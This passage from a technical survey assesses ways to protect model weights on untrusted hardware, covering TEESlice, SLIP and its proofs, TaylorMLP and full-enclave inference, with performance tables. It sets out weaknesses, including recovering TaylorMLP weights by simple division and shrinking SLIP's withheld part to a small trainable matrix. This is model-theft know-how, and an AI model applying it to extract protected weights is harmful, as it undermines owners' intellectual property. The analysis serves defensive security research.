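Besides withholding a few layers or disguising the rest, an owner can separate private weights from public ones before training, divide or transform individual weight matrices, or put the whole model in an enclave.

### Separating public and private weights before training

Zhang and colleagues concluded that earlier enclave designs failed because they exposed layers that private data had already changed. In their own design, TEESlice, the owner takes a public model as a fixed backbone and adds small private layers, called slices, that run alongside it. Only the slices learn from private data, and they stay in the enclave, so the only exposed weights are those of the public model, which anyone can download.

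Each slice carries activations from one backbone layer to another nearby, and is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it runs alongside. The network multiplies each slice's output by a trained number α, so a slice with a small α has little influence. Training begins with far too many slices for an enclave, and the owner then prunes them. The owner first deletes every slice with α below 0.05. In each later round, the owner measures the model's accuracy. If it is above 99% of the original model's, the owner saves the model, deletes the slices with the smallest α and retrains the rest. Otherwise, the owner retrains without deleting any slices. The owner deploys the last saved model.

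The GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, while the enclave runs the slices and the non-linear layers. The backbone's weights need no protection, but its activations do, because an attacker who recorded a slice's inputs and outputs could fit a copy of the slice by regression. The enclave therefore adds a random mask r to the activations h, modulo a prime p. The GPU applies its layer g to the masked values, and the enclave subtracts g(r) from the result. Suppose h = 5, r = 9, p = 11 and g doubles its input. The GPU receives 14 mod 11 = 3 and returns 6. The enclave computes 6 − 18 = −12, which is 10 modulo 11, the correct value of g(h).

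The enclave needs g(r) in advance and can safely use each mask only once, as with TransLinkGuard's noise. Zhang and colleagues treat computing g(r) as offline work, which the owner can also do.

Surrogates built against TEESlice were on average 1.24 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with about four times for the earlier designs. Li and colleagues report 1.32 times in the extended study. This advantage over the baseline is unlikely to come from leaked weights, since the attacker could download the backbone anyway. The advantage also varies a lot. With ResNet18, the surrogate beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 (31% against 20%) but did worse on CIFAR-100 (11% against 15%). In a test on CIFAR-100 with up to 30,000 queries, there was no significant difference between TEESlice and a completely withheld model.

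On average, the enclave ran 4.95% of the model's computation. The table shows images per second for CIFAR-10 on a desktop with an Intel SGX enclave and an Nvidia GTX 1080.

| Original network | Whole model in enclave | TEESlice | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 44.7 | 495.3 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 63.8 | 288.6 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 72.8 | 103.1 |

Every TEESlice model used ResNet18 as its backbone, so the comparison in the VGG16 row, which shows a very large gain, is between two different networks. Across all the tests, TEESlice was roughly 5 to 11 times as fast as a whole ResNet18 run in the enclave.

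The protected models were about as accurate as the originals on average, but less accurate on CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset. ResNet18's accuracy there fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, a bigger loss than the pruning rule should allow.

For language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA adapters as slices and prune those with the smallest weights. Attention causes a problem because it multiplies activations by each other. If the enclave masks both factors, the GPU computes

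(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q r_k + r_q k + r_q r_k

The enclave can prepare only the last term in advance, and removing the two middle terms takes as much work as the original multiplication. The group therefore replaces some attention parts with a linear version that masks can protect. Linear attention works less well, so the group uses training to determine how many parts it can replace without degrading the model too much.

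TEESlice also depends on a good public backbone. A model trained privately from random weights has no public part to expose. Its owner could use someone else's public model as the backbone, but the slices would then have to make up the whole difference in performance. Small slices probably can't do that if the private model is much better than public ones.

### Dividing each matrix

SLIP needs no public backbone and no retraining. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, divide individual weight matrices between a trusted machine, such as a cloud server or an enclave, and an untrusted device. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

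W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each component. The trusted machine keeps the k strongest, and the device gets the sum of the others. For example, with k = 1:

[6 4; 4 6] = [5 5; 5 5] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first component has strength 10 and the second has strength 2. For the input (3, 1), the full matrix gives (22, 18). The withheld part gives (20, 20) and the exposed part gives (2, −2). Splitting a matrix this small saves no work, but at a width of 4,096 with k = 50, the trusted machine does about 2.4% as many multiplications as the full matrix requires.

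In GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, removing fewer than ten components from certain matrices in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands. As with deleted layers, this measures the damage from removing the components, but not how hard they are to recover.

Refael and colleagues measured recovery by fine-tuning the exposed part of Phi-2 with LoRA for ten passes over Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, every exposed part performed at chance level. The model resisted recovery when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of it, but was easier to restore when the device held 99.4% or 99.9%. The attack was modest because it used a small public dataset and none of the victim model's answers.

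A better attack could use the structure of the decomposition. In the example, the exposed part points entirely along (1, −1). Singular directions are at right angles, so the missing component must point along (1, 1), and only its strength is unknown. Refael and colleagues recognise this problem and require k to be at least 2. But for any k, an attacker can use the exposed part of a square matrix to find the two k-dimensional spaces that contain the missing part. If the columns of A and B span those spaces, the missing part is AMBᵀ, where M is an unknown k × k matrix.

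With k = 50, an attacker would have to find 2,500 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in a matrix of width 4,096. Rounding would blur the two spaces somewhat, and matrices that aren't square leave more unknowns, but training only these numbers should still be far easier than training a whole replacement layer. The LoRA test doesn't use this shortcut.

SLIP masks activations the same way TEESlice does, but its latency estimate builds each mask from 50 stored noise vectors, a shortcut much like the reuse that Saini and colleagues exploited. The estimate also assumes k = 50 in ten blocks, a setting that was easier to restore in the recovery test.

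The estimate of 0.22 seconds for a simplified Llama 2 to process 32 tokens is also too low. The published formula gives 18.5 million transferred values, but the results list 1.85 million. The calculation also counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although each of the 70 divided matrices needs its own exchange. With both corrections, the transfers would take about eight seconds instead of 0.07. An enclave on the same device would avoid the network delay.

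### What the SLIP proofs cover

In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) prove two results about the exchange between the machines. The first is that a device that follows the protocol but studies everything it receives learns nothing beyond its own part of the model and the model's inputs and outputs. If the masks are truly random, this holds however much computing power the device has.

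The second result is a way to detect false answers from the device. The trusted machine chooses a random matrix Z and computes V = ZW_D in advance, where W_D is the exposed matrix. When the device receives x and returns y, the trusted machine checks whether Zy = Vx. If Z has m rows and the model has L layers, a false result passes this check with probability at most L / pᵐ. With 100 layers, two rows and a prime p near 2³¹, this bound is about 2 in 10¹⁷.

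Neither result shows that the exposed weights are useless to an attacker. Jain and colleagues call a decomposition "safe" if an attacker who has the exposed part can do no better than one who can only query the model. They assume that the singular value decomposition is safe but don't prove it. If the small matrix M is easy to train, the assumption is false even though the proofs are correct.

The proofs also cover feed-forward networks that compute with whole numbers modulo a prime and mask the inputs of every layer after the first. SLIP itself divides only some layers. When an undivided layer follows a divided one, the trusted machine sends the activations unmasked because the device has to process them. An attacker therefore gets the activations at the boundaries of each group of consecutive divided layers and can use them to fit the missing parts. The proofs also leave out threats from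 side channels, such as timing or power use, and from poor random numbers.

### Replacing weights with series coefficients

TaylorMLP works entirely on the user's machine, without an enclave. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, want customers to be able to test a model on private data before the owner gives them the real weights. The method replaces the last matrix W of each feed-forward part with coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point. If σ is the non-linear function, z its input, b a bias and z₀ the chosen point, the owner publishes

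Θ_ijn = W_ij σ⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀_j + b_j) / n!

for n = 0, 1, …, N, where σ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. Leaving out a constant, the user computes output i as the sum of Θ_ijn(z_j − z₀_j)ⁿ over j and n.

More terms make the result more accurate but slower to compute. Llama 3 8B matched its original benchmark accuracy with N = 4 and took 4.3 times as long per token. The owner wants this delay because it discourages customers from using the test version in a product.

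Simple division appears to recover the weights from the coefficients, with no training needed, although Wang and colleagues say that nobody can work back from one to the other. An attacker would know both z₀, which the user needs to run the model, and σ, which is a standard function. Llama 3 and Mistral have no bias b, so an attacker can calculate σ⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀_j) and divide it out. For example, the first derivative of Llama's non-linear function is 0.5 at zero. If z₀_j = 0 and the published first coefficient is 0.01, the weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If the model has a bias, an attacker can first find b from the ratio of two coefficients, which does not depend on W.

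The paper's evidence of security comes instead from training attacks. In one, Wang and colleagues replaced the 1.31 billion protected weights of Llama 3 8B with random values and trained the model to match the original's output probabilities. The resulting model had a perplexity of about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original.

The attacker trained too little for this result to mean much. Training made one pass over 35,600 web documents in batches of 64, which is about 556 steps. At 500 tokens per document, that is about 18 million tokens, roughly a twentieth of the largest amount Gromov and colleagues used to repair shortened models. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell steadily to zero. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.003 in total. Random weights in such models typically start at around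 0.02 in size, so most would have stayed close to their random values.

### Putting the whole model in an enclave

Running the whole model in an enclave leaves the attacker no exposed layers from which to rebuild the rest. On current data-centre hardware, this usually reduces throughput by less than 10%, though on Intel server processors it also increases the time per token by up to 20%. Chrapek and colleagues found that these processors can be cheaper than H100 GPUs for some workloads.

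Services can also protect the customer's data. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, ran a public model and a private adapter together in an Intel enclave on a cloud server. Before the customer sends the input and the adapter's owner sends the decryption key, each checks which software the enclave is running. The service gave exactly the same answers as ordinary inference in 400 test dialogues and took 0.9% longer. Both ran inside the enclave, so the 0.9% includes only the time for the service's extra steps, not any slowdown from the enclave itself.

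For a long time, running a model in an enclave was harder on phones, because their enclaves usually have little memory and no access to the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that speeds up AI models. On a development board, a simple enclave version of Llama 3 8B took almost 12 seconds to start up and another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the main processor.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this delay in Arm TrustZone, the enclave in most phones. It runs the first layers while it loads and decrypts the remaining weights in the order the model needs them, then returns the memory to other apps. A small driver inside the enclave lets TZ-LLM share the NPU with the rest of the phone.

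In tests on the same board with four models of 1.1 to 8 billion weights, TZ-LLM took 5–28% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected model that also loads from storage, and it generated later tokens 1–5% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token for short prompts, but only 13–19% longer for 512-token prompts. Keeping some of the weights in protected memory shortens the wait.

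These results weaken the usual argument for partitioning on phones, but app developers can't adopt TZ-LLM on their own because it requires changes to both the phone's operating system and the enclave's. TrustZone also leaves memory unencrypted, so someone with physical access could try to read the weights from the memory chips.

### Where partitioning still has a purpose

Partitioning remains useful on machines whose fast processor has no enclave, mainly those with consumer graphics cards. In June 2024, according to Li and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000, while an RTX 4090, which lacks an enclave mode, cost less than $2,000. For a fine-tuned public model on such a machine, TEESlice is a better choice than withholding a few finished layers because it exposes no part of the model that was trained on private data.

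Owners may also expose layers for reasons other than speed. SOLID exposes them so that customers can fine-tune them, and volunteer networks do so because no participant can hold the whole model.

Even an enclave that holds the whole model doesn't stop someone from copying the model through queries. Li, Ma and Yan exclude such copying from the threats they address, and Refael and colleagues say that SLIP doesn't prevent it. The risk may be greater on a customer's own hardware, where the model's owner can't watch for suspicious queries. An enclave could stop answering after a set number of queries, but a busy customer may legitimately need as many answers as a thief.
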